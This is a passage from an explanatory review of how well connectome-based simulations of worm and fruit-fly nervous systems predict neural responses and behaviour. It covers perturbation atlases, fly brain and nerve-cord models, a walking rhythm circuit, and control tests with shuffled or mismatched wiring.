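They then stimulated each neuron in the model and compared the effects with responses in worms whose recordings they had not used for fitting. The model predicted these responses 92% as well as responses in one group of worms predict those in another. If the responses in two groups correlated at 0.5, for example, a model that did 92% as well would correlate with them at 0.46. The 92% is therefore not the share of predictions that were right. Responses to the same stimulation vary a great deal, both between worms and between trials in one worm, and sometimes change sign, so the standard is lower than it sounds. It is still reasonable, because no model of a typical worm can be expected to predict differences peculiar to one worm or one trial.

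The model successfully predicted some pairs of neurons with no direct connection, which it accounted for by signals passing through several neurons. It could also predict a neuron's activity from that of the others.

The control experiments are the best evidence that the wiring itself contributed. The model did much worse when Creamer and colleagues shuffled the connectome but kept the number of connections the same. Allowing connections that the connectome lacks did not improve the model's predictions of responses to stimulation.

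| Model | Permitted connections | Strengths | Match with measured responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randi and colleagues, simulation | connectome | from anatomy | R² below 0 |
| Randi and colleagues, fitted version | connectome | fitted | better, but still poor |
| Creamer and colleagues, main model | connectome | fitted | 92% of reproducibility |
| Creamer and colleagues, null wiring | shuffled connectome | fitted | much worse |
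| Creamer and colleagues, enlarged wiring | connectome and extra connections | fitted | no improvement on the main model |

The worm's connectome is hard to infer from recordings of activity alone. In *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with recordings of 21 worms that were responding to sensory stimuli, without stimulating individual neurons. When comparing a pair of neurons that had a synapse with a pair that didn't, their method ranked the connected pair higher about 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It did slightly better, at 64%, when they scored it against the atlas instead. Correlating the neurons' activity predicted the wiring almost as well as their method did (also about 58%). The recordings captured only four images a second, too few to follow the fastest signals.

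### How both results can be right

The results of 2023 and 2024 are compatible because they concern different claims. Randi and colleagues showed that nobody can yet infer the strength and sign of the worm's connections from its anatomy well enough to predict how signals spread. Creamer and colleagues showed that the pattern of connections is very informative once someone has estimated their strengths from perturbation experiments. Both results fit Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory that a connectome narrows down the possible networks and recordings supply much of the missing information.

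Randi and colleagues also fitted the strengths, but the match in the table is still poor, so fitting alone cannot explain the later model's success. Part of the difference is probably due to scoring. An R² of 1 would require a perfect match with noisy measurements, which no model could achieve, while the 92% is relative to what the noise allows. Randi and colleagues also compared a single averaged response for each pair and made simplifying assumptions in their fit, whereas the later model describes how activity develops over time.

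The role of neuropeptides is harder to settle. Leifer told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires", and the 53 candidates for purely wireless signalling make up 4% of the functional connections in the atlas. That is a lower bound on the share involving wireless signalling, since many pairs may communicate by both routes. Creamer added that wireless signalling may be very important for an individual connection, and that variation between worms could hide some of it. Adding wireless connections to a model also means estimating more numbers from the same recordings, which could offset a small real benefit.

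A fitted model can also predict a wireless signal correctly for the wrong reason. For instance, it could reproduce the effect of RID on URX by giving large weights to the fragile wired route between them. The mutants suggest that this explanation would be wrong, and the model's predictions would probably fail if someone blocked the neuropeptide. A good test would be to fit the model to normal worms and then predict the responses of *unc-31* mutants. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine who did not take part in the work, suggested testing the model on a part of the connectome with well-understood pathways, such as the sensory system.

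In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pillow and others propose a similar combination of wiring and perturbation for the fly. Their method uses the connectome as a starting assumption about which neurons can affect each other, and random stimulation with light to estimate how strongly they do. They call the resulting causal map the "effectome". They tested the method on simulated brains, where they could check its estimates against the true strengths.

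### Internal states, individual worms and behaviour

The linear model has one fixed set of strengths, but a worm's neurons can change roles. Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, recorded brain activity and behaviour together and found that some identified neurons change which aspects of behaviour their activity reflects, depending on the worm's state. Worms can also learn within a single minute-long trial. For that reason, *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* argues that functional maps averaged over many trials cannot explain how behaviour changes from moment to moment.

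Neuromodulators are one cause of such changes. Neuroscience News' *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns* describes an MIT experiment on worms following a smell. Without the neuromodulator tyramine, the worms got stuck moving backward or failed to make the turn they had planned.

A linear model may be particularly unsuited to this kind of switching. A stable linear network has only one resting state, so it could not reproduce the two-neuron switch described earlier, which stays in whichever state an experimenter last pushed it into. A linear model may work well for brief disturbances around one typical state but fail when the worm changes state. The atlas cannot rule this out, because the researchers stimulated one neuron at a time. They say that measuring how neurons interact will require stimulating several at once. Leifer's group also wants to see how signalling changes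 when worms are put into a particular state, such as hunger.

It is also unknown how well the model would predict neural activity in an individual worm. The atlas averages data from 113 genetically identical animals, whose neurons often responded differently to the same stimulation. As noted in an essay in The Transmitter (2026), the worm's wiring, gene expression and activity data all come from different individuals, so researchers cannot tell how much of the variation is due to differences in wiring and how much to physiology or what a worm was doing just before the stimulus. According to the essay, the datasets are also too small to model the whole worm's behaviour from interactions between neurons.

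The largest gap is in behaviour, because the 92% score concerns calcium signals in immobilised worms. The genetic additions also slowed this strain, which crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second when free to move, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. A correct model of these worms' neural activity might therefore not apply to a healthy worm searching for food.

Some newer models come closer to movement. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates a core group of neurons that control crawling, and compares the effects of stimulating each simulated neuron with those in the atlas. Without stimulation, the simulated network settles into a state in which the neurons for forward movement are more active than those for reversing. This suggests a bias towards crawling forward, but the result describes neural activity rather than movement.

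*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) predicts a worm's changing posture from recordings of its neurons, without using its wiring. The researchers considered learning a full model based on connectivity, but each experiment records only some of the neurons, so they chose a simpler model that treats the neurons as independent of one another once the worm's behaviour is known.

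A demanding test of a connectome-based model would be to predict, before the experiment, how stimulating a given neuron will change a freely crawling worm's course, and whether a hungry worm will respond differently from a fed one. Making a simulated body move would not be enough, since other researchers have used the worm's connectome to drive a simulated fly's body.

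## Simulations built from brain wiring, tested against living animals

Fruit flies allow many tests of this kind because biologists can breed flies in which light switches a chosen cell type on or off. For many cell types, biologists already know how the fly responds. Researchers can make the same change in a simulated fly brain and check whether the right neurons react.

Some modellers fill in the missing physiology with typical values from earlier measurements, and some draw the values at random. Others train the simulation until it can do the task they believe the circuit performs.

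### Feeding and grooming

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, made the simplest choice and gave every neuron the same physiology. Their simulation covers 127,400 neurons of the female fly brain. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a standard model that follows the voltage across a cell's membrane. Input from other neurons pushes the voltage up or down, and it leaks back towards its resting value when the input stops. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the voltage resets. Two equations describe what happens between spikes:

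τₘ dv/dt = (v₀ − v) + u

τₛ du/dt = −u

Here v is the voltage, v₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and u is the combined input from other neurons. The voltage decays towards v₀ over about 20 milliseconds (τₘ), and an input fades over about 5 milliseconds (τₛ). When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to −52 millivolts and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. Its spike changes u in every neuron it connects to 1.8 milliseconds later, by 0.275 millivolts per synapse. The spike raises u if the firing neuron is excitatory and lowers it if the neuron is inhibitory.

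A spike arriving through ten excitatory synapses adds 2.75 millivolts to u, but u fades while v is still rising, so the voltage climbs by only about 0.43 millivolts. The neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, which would take about 17 such spikes arriving together, or a single spike through about 160 synapses. Few connections in the fly brain are that strong, so a simulated neuron usually fires only when many inputs coincide.

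Shiu and colleagues took the synapse counts and predicted neurotransmitters from the connectome, and the other numbers from earlier models and recordings. The only value they chose themselves was 0.275 millivolts per synapse. According to Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), who later reused the model in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Shiu and colleagues set this value so that sugar would activate a motor neuron of the proboscis, the fly's extendable mouthpart. That response is therefore a calibration rather than a prediction.

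The motor neuron, MN9, lifts the largest segment of the proboscis when a hungry fly tastes food. In their largest test, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 cell types in the fly's feeding centre, one at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. They compared the results with MN9's activity when they stimulated the same cell types in the simulation:

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
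|---|---|---|
| MN9 fired in the simulation | 10 | 1 |
| MN9 stayed silent | 4 | 91 |

The simulation correctly predicted whether a cell type would move the proboscis for 101 of the 106 types (95%). Always predicting no movement would have been right for 87% of them, because few cell types move the proboscis. More impressively, 10 of the 11 cell types that the simulation predicted would move it did.

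The best evidence comes from predictions about biology that nobody knew beforehand. One concerned a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which earlier research had linked to an attraction to slightly salty food. In the simulation, these neurons suppressed MN9, but too weakly to cancel a strong sugar signal. As predicted, activating the Ir94e neurons in living flies made them less likely to extend the proboscis to a weak sugar solution but did not stop them responding to a strong one. Activating the neurons for bitter taste stopped the response even to the strong solution.

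The simulation also predicted how two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna affect aBN1, a neuron that triggers antennal grooming. The groups connect directly to aBN1 through 103 and 78 synapses. Only the group with 103 synapses activated it strongly in the simulation, and recordings from flies confirmed this, although the wiring diagram would lead a reader to expect both groups to activate it. The other group also excites three neurons that seem to inhibit aBN1. When the researchers silenced those three in the simulation, the group did activate aBN1. They had not tried this in flies, so it remained a hypothesis that inhibition explains the difference between the groups.

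Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of their simulation's predictions, and 91% agreed with experiments. The figure was 84% without the screen of 106 cell types, where most answers were "no" and easy to predict. Another group has since used the simulation to find neurons that regulate walking.

Most of these predictions are about whether a neuron responds or matters, not how much, and Shiu and colleagues say the absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. Kyllmann and Keesey go further, arguing that such models can only support predictions about populations of neurons because they leave out each cell's excitability and the way its branches combine inputs. That seems too strict for yes-or-no predictions about single cell types, since most of those were correct.

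The wrong predictions have identifiable causes. The simulation has no activity until someone stimulates it, so an inhibitory neuron activated alone has nothing to inhibit. Activating Phantom, an inhibitory cell type, makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably by silencing a second inhibitory neuron that normally suppresses the feeding circuit. In the simulation that second neuron is already silent, so activating Phantom has no effect.

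In the simulation, a cell type called Usnea also had no important role, although flies need it to respond normally to sugar. When the researchers disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea were silent. Usnea may therefore signal through neuropeptides, as some of the worm's neurons seem to do.

### The rhythm of walking

Many animals can walk without input from the brain. Biologists explain this with a central pattern generator (CPG), a circuit in the spinal cord or nerve cord that turns a steady command into a rhythm. But nobody had identified one for walking in any animal. In *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies*, the biologist John Tuthill told The Transmitter that in textbooks "people just draw a circle and write CPG in it".

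Tuthill's group looked for the circuit in the connectome of the fly's nerve cord. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (2025), Pugliese, Chou and colleagues simulated the 4,604 neurons that control a male fly's front legs. *Nature* published the final version on 28 October 2026 as *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*.

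The simulation uses an equation much like the standard one for neural activity, with a response function that levels off at a maximum firing rate. The connectome gave the synapse counts and their likely signs (excitatory or inhibitory). Each neuron also needed a gain, a threshold, a maximum rate and a time constant, for a total of 18,416 unknown numbers. Pugliese and colleagues drew these numbers at random from plausible ranges instead of fitting them, and repeated each simulation with many different draws. If nearly every draw gives the same result, that result does not depend on the exact values.

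The researchers simulated a steady input to each of 933 excitatory neurons that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, and scored the regularity of the resulting rhythm in the leg motor neurons from 0 to 1. Only 37 neurons scored above 0.5 on average. DNg100, which biologists already knew can make even a headless fly walk, was among the highest-scoring. It also produced rhythms in a simulation of a female's nerve cord, and adding random errors of up to 10% to the synapse counts made little difference.

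The researchers then removed neurons from the male network one by one, putting a neuron back whenever the rhythm stopped without it. In 62% of 1,024 attempts they ended up with the same three neurons, two excitatory (E1 and E2) and one inhibitory (I1). The rhythm arises as follows:

1. DNg100 excites E1 through 187 synapses.
2. E1 excites E2 through 539 synapses.
3. E2 excites I1, which takes a moment to become active.
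4. I1 inhibits both E1 and E2, and they fall silent.
5. I1 loses its input and falls silent too. DNg100 is still active, so E1 starts again.

None of the simulated neurons can produce a rhythm alone. In the female's nerve cord, the same procedure usually ended with four neurons, including E1, E2 and a different inhibitory neuron. Silencing E1 or E2 in the full simulation stopped the rhythm, but silencing I1 did not, because other inhibitory neurons took over its role.

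Pugliese and colleagues tested two of the simulation's predictions in headless flies. Stronger input to DNg100 had produced a faster rhythm in the simulation, and when they shone a stronger light on DNg100 in seven flies, the flies stepped faster. They had also used the simulation to identify DNb08, a cell type whose function nobody had investigated. Activating it in ten flies made their front and middle legs move rhythmically, although the movement looked more like a leg searching for a foothold than like walking.

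These experiments confirm what the command neurons do, but they do not show that the three-neuron circuit generates the rhythm in a living fly. The obvious test is to silence E1 or E2 and see whether the legs stop. Researchers could not do this at the time of the preprint because nobody had bred flies that let them target those neurons specifically.

The simulation also got some things wrong. Its left and right legs did not keep a consistent rhythm with each other, and some important leg muscles received either no signal or one without a rhythm. Activating DNg100 more strongly did not speed up the three-neuron circuit on its own, so other neurons must control the pace. The simulated rhythm matched the stepping rate of real flies, roughly 7 to 15 steps a second, but the match depended on the range of time constants the researchers chose.

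Random physiology works here, though it rarely gave Prinz and colleagues a realistic lobster rhythm, probably mainly because the fly simulation had an easier test to pass. It only had to make some leg motor neurons oscillate regularly, a test that Pugliese and colleagues themselves call permissive, whereas the lobster circuits had to match real animals in detail.

An independent group, Salil Bidaye's laboratory, found a partly different circuit. According to The Transmitter, the group traced the connections from several command neurons that start or stop walking and found that they converge on five neurons. Only one of these belongs to the three-neuron circuit, and two belong to a larger circuit that Pugliese and colleagues found for DNb08. Bidaye's circuit also inhibits its counterpart on the opposite side of the body, which could explain how left and right legs alternate. Both groups attribute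 the differences to their methods. They agree that the nerve cord contains a dedicated rhythm generator, but it is still uncertain exactly which neurons belong to it.

### Detecting motion

Detecting motion depends much more on physiology. When Lappalainen and colleagues gave their simulation of the fly's visual system random values, it was good at predicting whether each cell type responds more strongly to light getting brighter or darker, but poor at predicting which neurons respond to motion in a particular direction.

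The researchers therefore trained the simulation. The connectome determined the connections among its 64 cell types, and gene expression studies indicated whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. The researchers showed the network video clips and adjusted its 734 remaining parameters until a second, smaller network could use its activity to work out how everything in the picture was moving. The second network received the activity from only one instant at a time, so the simulated fly circuit had to make the comparisons between moments that motion detection requires. The training used no recordings of neural activity.

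Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the network, which ended up with different values, and focused on the ten that detected motion best. They then compared the activity in these versions with measurements from 26 earlier studies of real flies. The median of the ensemble correctly predicted whether cells prefer brightening or darkening for all 32 cell types where experiments had established the preference. The single best version was correct for 30.

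The trained models also correctly predicted that the fly's main motion detectors, T4 and T5, are sensitive to direction and that the cells feeding them are not. Searching the connectome for neurons with lopsided inputs would not have been enough to show this. A neuron needs such inputs to detect direction, but of the 19 cell types that the researchers estimated have them, the models predicted that only 12 respond to direction. The models also predicted that a cell type called TmY3 might detect motion through a pathway separate from T4 and T5, which experimenters could check.

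The models' agreement with 26 studies is strong evidence that they predict recorded activity, even though the recordings existed before the models. It does not show that training always finds the fly's own solution. Two groups of trained models had nearly equal task errors, 5.297 and 5.316, but one cell type preferred opposite directions of motion in the two groups. At least one group must be wrong about the fly, and the task errors give almost no indication which. A single recording from that cell type could settle this, as Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory would suggest.

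The method also requires knowing what a circuit is for. That was easy for motion vision, which biologists have studied for decades, but is harder for a circuit deep in the brain that takes part in several behaviours. The motion vision model, flyvis, is public and anyone can read every number in it, so researchers have also used it to test interpretability methods.

Some of the same researchers have applied the approach to movement. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes a model, shown at the 2026 meeting of the Society for Neuroscience, in which motor neurons from a nerve cord map drive each of the 96 leg muscles in a digital fly. When the researchers prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, activity in a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord resembled recordings from living flies. Activating those neurons while the digital fly walked forward made it turn. The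 team had not yet released the model, so other laboratories could not check it.

### Interventions in the mouse cortex

In the *eLife* study of cortical models mentioned earlier, researchers measured how wrong a model's predictions about interventions can be even when it matches recorded activity. They had no connectome, so they fitted all the connection strengths to recordings. They compared a standard network, in which any neuron can excite or inhibit any other, with one constrained by some general facts about the cortex. In the constrained network, neurons fire spikes, each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, inhibitory neurons connect only within their own area, and long-range connections are sparse.

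The researchers first tried both types of network on artificial circuits made of two areas, A and B. In one circuit, signals passed only from A to B, while in the other they passed both ways. Without interventions, the two circuits behaved almost identically, so the researchers could not tell them apart using ordinary recordings. They then activated or silenced area B and used each fitted network to predict how this would change the share of trials in which area A became active. The standard network's predictions were wrong by 48.5 percentage points on average, and the constrained network's by 7.

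The researchers then used recordings from real mice trained to lick a spout for water after they felt something touch a whisker. They fitted networks of 1,500 neurons to activity in six areas of the cortex, using no trials in which an area was silenced. They then predicted how silencing each area with light would change how often the mice licked. The constrained network's predictions were off by an average of 16 percentage points, a significantly smaller error than the standard network's. They were accurate for three of the areas but tended to underestimate the effect of silencing the other three.

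In both tests, the standard network had matched the undisturbed recordings more closely, so comparing the models only on ordinary activity would have led to choosing the worse one. The rules on excitation and inhibition accounted for most of the constrained network's advantage, while simulating spikes made little difference. This makes sense because the light acted on inhibitory neurons, and a model that lets those neurons excite their targets or reach into distant areas will get the immediate effects wrong. Even coarse knowledge of a brain's structure can therefore improve predictions about interventions, if it concerns the parts that the intervention affects.

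### A whole nervous system without tuning

The most extensive test so far is by Minnick and colleagues. They took the equations and every parameter from Shiu and colleagues, including the 0.275 millivolts, and applied them without any tuning to a female fly's brain and nerve cord together. The simulation has 172,433 neurons. (It includes some 6,400 cells, mostly glia, that are not neurons at all. The researchers left them in because they hardly affect the activity.)

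They chose 15 pathways whose role in living flies was already known, stimulated the start of each one and recorded from the neurons at the end. Before running a test, they wrote down what would count as success. To pass, a signal had to arrive, meet the criterion they had set for the animal's behaviour and largely disappear when they shuffled the connections. Seven pathways passed, four passed only with a qualification and four failed:

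| Pathway | Role in living flies | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar on the mouthparts | extends the proboscis | passed |
| Bitter taste | suppresses that response | passed |
| LPLC2 | detects approaching objects, triggers escape | passed |
| LPLC2 and LC4 together | the same | passed |
| DNa02 | turning | passed |
| PFL3 | turning | passed |
| DNg12 | grooming with the front legs | passed |
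| Giant fibre to its motor neuron | take-off | passed after the researchers added an electrical synapse |
| DNa01 | turning | passed with background activity, on the left only |
| DNp09 | walking forward, running or freezing | had an effect with background activity, but the opposite of the one expected |
| MDN | walking backward | signal arrived, but the simulated legs have no direction |
| Sugar on the legs | extends the proboscis | failed |
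| LC4 alone | triggers escape | failed at the chosen input strength |
| LC16 | retreat | failed |
| LC10a | courtship | failed, because the shuffled network responded too |

The simulation correctly predicted the effect of bitter taste, which was a surprise. From reading the wiring map, Minnick and colleagues had expected the simulation to get this pathway wrong, because the most direct routes from the bitter-sensing neurons to MN9 are mostly excitatory.

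Whether a pathway transmits a signal depends largely on its share of the target neuron's input synapses. Sugar-sensing neurons on the mouthparts act on MN9 through relay neurons that supply 7.6% of its input synapses, and LPLC2 supplies 6.5% of the giant fibre's. Both pathways transmitted signals. LC4 supplies 2.2% of the giant fibre's, and it transmitted only when the researchers doubled its input rate. Every tested pathway onto a single identified neuron transmitted at some input rate if it supplied at least 2% of that neuron's input synapses, and none did at 0.03% or less.

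This rule helps decide when a wiring diagram is likely to be enough, but the exact boundary is uncertain. The only natural pathway between 0.03% and 2.2% was the one from the giant fibre to its motor neuron, which supplies 0.5% and failed. The boundary also depends on the synapse strength chosen for the model, so the 2% figure may not hold for real flies.

### Why the untuned simulation fails

In living flies, the giant fibre connects to the take-off motor neuron through an electrical synapse, which is missing from the connectome. The connectome has only 13 chemical synapses between the two cells. When Minnick and colleagues manually added a connection on each side to the simulation, the motor neuron responded once that connection was as strong as 104 chemical synapses.

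Like Phantom's failure, the failures in steering come from the simulated network's lack of ongoing activity. When DNa02 becomes active on one side of a walking fly, it shortens the strides on that side and the fly turns towards that side. The silent network has no leg activity to reduce, so activating DNa02 in the simulation increased activity on that side, which would turn the simulated body the wrong way. DNa02 and PFL3 still count among the seven passes because the researchers required only that leg activity be higher on the stimulated side. Both would have failed a stricter test of the direction of turning.

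Giving every neuron random input at two spikes a second made the steering neurons act more like those in real flies. DNa02 reduced leg activity on its own side, although the effect just missed the threshold the researchers had set. But the same input weakened the response to sugar so much that it no longer passed its test. Adding a missing piece of physiology can therefore break a prediction that worked without it, at least when the addition is as crude as uniform noise.

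The simulation was least accurate for smell. An odour activated 68% of the simulated Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly. Two different odours produced nearly the same pattern of activity. Once started, this activity continued without any odour.

A wrongly predicted neurotransmitter is part of the reason. In real flies, a large neuron called APL inhibits the Kenyon cells and keeps their activity sparse, but software had classified its transmitter as acetylcholine, so in the simulation it excites them. Correcting APL's transmitter lowered the share of active Kenyon cells only to 42%, and correcting every neuron whose transmitter biologists have verified gave the same result.

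The larger cause lies a stage earlier, in the antennal lobe, which receives signals from the smell receptors. Excitatory neurons there form a loop with the neurons that pass the signal on to the mushroom body. In the fly, much of this excitation passes through electrical synapses, but the simulation gives every chemical synapse in the loop its full strength, and the loop's activity sustains itself. When Minnick and colleagues reduced the output of these excitatory neurons to 15%, about 6% of the Kenyon cells responded, as in real flies. The reduction is a fitted parameter, so the corrected simulation is no longer untuned.

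The same parameters can also give different results on a different map. In the brain simulated by Shiu and colleagues, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second reliably activated MN9, and stimulating the water-sensing neurons could also activate it. In the newer simulation, the sugar-sensing neurons had to be stimulated at a higher rate, and stimulating the water-sensing neurons had no effect. Incomplete mapping may be one reason, since Kenyon cells in the newer simulation's map have about a fifth as many outgoing synapses as in an earlier map.

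### Giving the simulation a body

Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation of a fly's body, and placed it in nine arenas with walls and a total of 32 odour sources. Over 20 runs in each arena, the simulated fly reached 95% of the sources. When they rewired the network at random but kept the number and signs of each neuron's connections, the fly reached 18%.

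They also recorded the leg commands from successful runs and replayed them, regardless of what the fly sensed, with the fly turned 30 degrees to one side. This fly reached only 2% of the sources, while one that could use its senses reached 94% from the same starting position. The simulated fly was therefore correcting its course as it went, not following a fixed sequence of movements.

The 95% looks like a connectome finding its way to food, but rules that the researchers wrote by hand do much of the work:

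- *Smell and sight.* A formula converts the odour at each side of the head, and the darkness of approaching objects, into firing rates for the sensory neurons.
- *Turning.* A second formula works out directly from the arena which side smells stronger. The fly turns towards that side if a number from the network, called the valence, is positive, and away from it if the valence is negative.
- *Avoiding walls.* Another formula slows the legs on one side when something looms ahead. The network's DNa02 neurons can influence which side.
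- *Walking.* The stepping rhythm comes from the body model, and the leg motor neurons only adjust the size of each leg's steps.

The network thus helps the fly find the food mainly through the valence, which is the activity of neurons that promote approach minus the activity of those that promote avoidance. Minnick and colleagues tested how much the valence matters by deleting the mushroom body, which produces it. The fly then reached none of the three sources in a smaller arena. But when they replaced the valence with a constant, 1.44, the fly reached all three in every run without a mushroom body.

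So for this task, a fixed positive number can replace thousands of neurons. The intact network did little more than supply such a number, since the mushroom body's total output hardly varied from run to run. Shuffling the wiring reduces the valence to less than a tenth of its usual value, which shows that the valence depends on the measured connections. But neither result shows that the connectome can determine where a smell is coming from.

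The researchers also switched off all the turning rules and activated single command neurons to see how the leg motor neurons alone would move the body. The results were mixed. With the smell receptors active, activating DNa01 turned the simulated fly towards the stimulated side, as it does in real flies. Activating DNa02 on one side had no clear effect at the standard level of smell input. Activating DNp09 turned the simulated fly in the right direction but slowed it down, whereas it makes a real fly walk forward.

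Finally, the researchers tested whether the simulated fly could learn to avoid an odour. Real flies learn this when dopamine weakens certain connections from the Kenyon cells. The researchers imposed this weakening while the simulated fly approached an odour, and after training none of the 20 flies reached the source. However, the flies also failed to reach it when the punishment signal had been applied with no odour present. Only this control revealed that the untuned simulation had produced the right behaviour through the wrong mechanism. Its Kenyon cells were firing all the time, so the fly could not link the punishment to the smell. After the researchers repaired the antennal lobe, only flies that had experienced the odour and the punishment together avoided the odour.

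Minnick and colleagues did not test living flies, but their results suggest experiments to try. If they are right about steering, DNa01 and DNa02 should have little effect when the leg circuits are quiet. And a real fly whose Kenyon cells fire without an odour should learn from punishment alone to avoid a smell.

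## Control experiments: shuffled, mirrored and mismatched wiring

A simulated animal can behave correctly for reasons that have little to do with its connectome. The body model may supply the rhythm of its steps, hand-written rules may steer it, or a trained network between brain and body may have learned to produce the right movements from whatever signals it receives. To test whether the wiring matters, researchers replace it, keep everything else the same and check whether the behaviour persists. The replacement is usually a null wiring, a shuffled version of the same connectome. In 2026 one group instead used the nervous system of a different animal.

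### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and their team at the University of Washington connected a simulation of the *C. elegans* nervous system to a simulated fruit fly's body. *eLife* published their paper, *The digital sphinx*, with three reviews in August 2026. The virtual fly walked realistically, even though a worm has no legs and so its nervous system cannot contain a circuit for six-legged walking.

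It worked as follows:

1. The virtual body has 148 sensors that track its posture and movement. Their signals reach the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random combinations.
2. Activity spreads through the 302 simulated neurons. Their connections come from the worm's connectome and their physiology is assumed. Training changes neither.
3. An artificial neural network reads the activity of the worm's 140 motor neurons and sets the turning forces at 42 places in the fly's body.
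4. Deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, adjusts this artificial network until the body moves like a real fly.

All the learning takes place in the artificial network, so Brunton's team expected a randomly connected network to work as well as the worm's. Engineers have long used random networks this way, in a method called reservoir computing. A fixed network (the reservoir) turns its input into many different signals, and training adjusts only the readout that combines them. Even a readout that only takes a weighted sum of 140 independently varying signals can match any desired curve exactly at 140 moments, and the sphinx's readout is more flexible than that.

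The team concluded that training a network with many adjustable parameters to imitate behaviour reveals little or nothing about biology, even if part of the network comes from a connectome. They want modellers to make predictions that experiments could refute.

The reviewers largely agreed with the warning but had reservations about the evidence, because the team had not replaced the worm's connectome with a random network, a shuffled connectome or a simple rhythm generator. The sphinx therefore shows that a virtual fly can walk without a fly's connectome, but not that any network would work.

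Two reviewers also suspected that the worm's wiring contributed something meaningful. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so their wiring may generate rhythms that the readout could turn into steps. One of them thought the worm's connectome would probably be harder to adapt to other tasks, such as navigating by sight. Another reviewer thought the warning should cover every model with many fitted parameters, not only those trained by reinforcement learning.

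The hardest question in the reviews was how the team would have recognised a meaningless model if they had not built it that way on purpose. If they had put a fly's connectome in the middle and connected the senses properly, the virtual fly would have walked, but its walking would not have shown whether the connectome was responsible.

### Virtual flies in public

That was roughly the situation in March 2026, when the San Francisco company Eon Systems said it had "uploaded" a fly's brain and published a video in which the brain appeared to steer a virtual body. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join a fly brain connectome, part of the fly's visual system and the NeuroMechFly body. Srinivas Turaga, who helped build the flyvis simulation of motion vision, said that any random network connected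 to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Eon had not published its methods, so nobody outside the company could check whether its fly was more accurate than a random network.

Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, was the lead author of the 2024 brain model that predicted feeding and grooming responses. He told The Transmitter that the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model, which is a much weaker claim than calling it an upload.

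Accounts of Eon's fly have also credited it with 91% accuracy. The figure probably comes from the 2024 model, since 91% of its checkable predictions agreed with experiments. That model had no body, so if the figure came from there, it does not measure how closely the virtual fly's behaviour matches a real fly's.

The release of the male fly's connectome in September led to many home-made demonstrations in which a fly brain seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber, run Doom, act in Minecraft or control a robot. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind them. Most of the demonstrations with available code did not include a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly's creator said that it was overtrained on a single track and could not play others. It made little use of visual input, so it was close to replaying a fixed sequence.

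Other projects trained a very flexible network on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome's own connection strengths. Mineault welcomes the public interest and thinks some real science may come of it, but considers a working loop through an intact connectome an unsolved problem. A simple check for any of these demonstrations would be to shuffle the wiring, repeat the training and see whether the fly still plays.

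### What a shuffle keeps and what it destroys

The most common way to make a null wiring is to swap connections in pairs. If neuron A connects to B, and C connects to D, the swap connects A to D and C to B instead. Repeating this replaces the neurons' original partners without changing how many incoming and outgoing connections each neuron has. Other methods preserve more or less of the original wiring, and what they preserve determines what a comparison can show.

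| Replacement wiring | What it keeps | What a better score for the real wiring could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | numbers of neurons and connections | the connectome is not random, perhaps only because some neurons have far more connections than others |
| Swapped connections | also each neuron's number of inputs and outputs | it matters which neurons connect |
| Connections swapped within cell types | also the number of connections between each pair of types | it matters which individual cells connect |
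| Shuffled strengths | which neurons connect | it matters which connections are strong |

A shuffle can also add something the brain lacks. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) evolved simulated animals that searched for food over 600 generations, some with a compressed fly connectome and others with shuffled wiring. In the connectome, only 0.012% of the smell neurons' output goes directly to the neurons that carry commands to the body. Two standard shuffles raised this to more than 10%, which gave the control animals a shortcut from smell to movement.

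Park found no difference in average fitness between the real and shuffled wirings over the whole run. In the last test under shared conditions, the connectome did worse than both controls. A direct route from smell to movement may well suit an animal that only has to find food, but a real fly must also learn, court and escape.

Random wiring may also need more space than a brain has. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compares the fly's visual wiring with several kinds of random network. The random networks with no limit on connection length recognised shapes better than the real wiring, but their connections were much longer in total.

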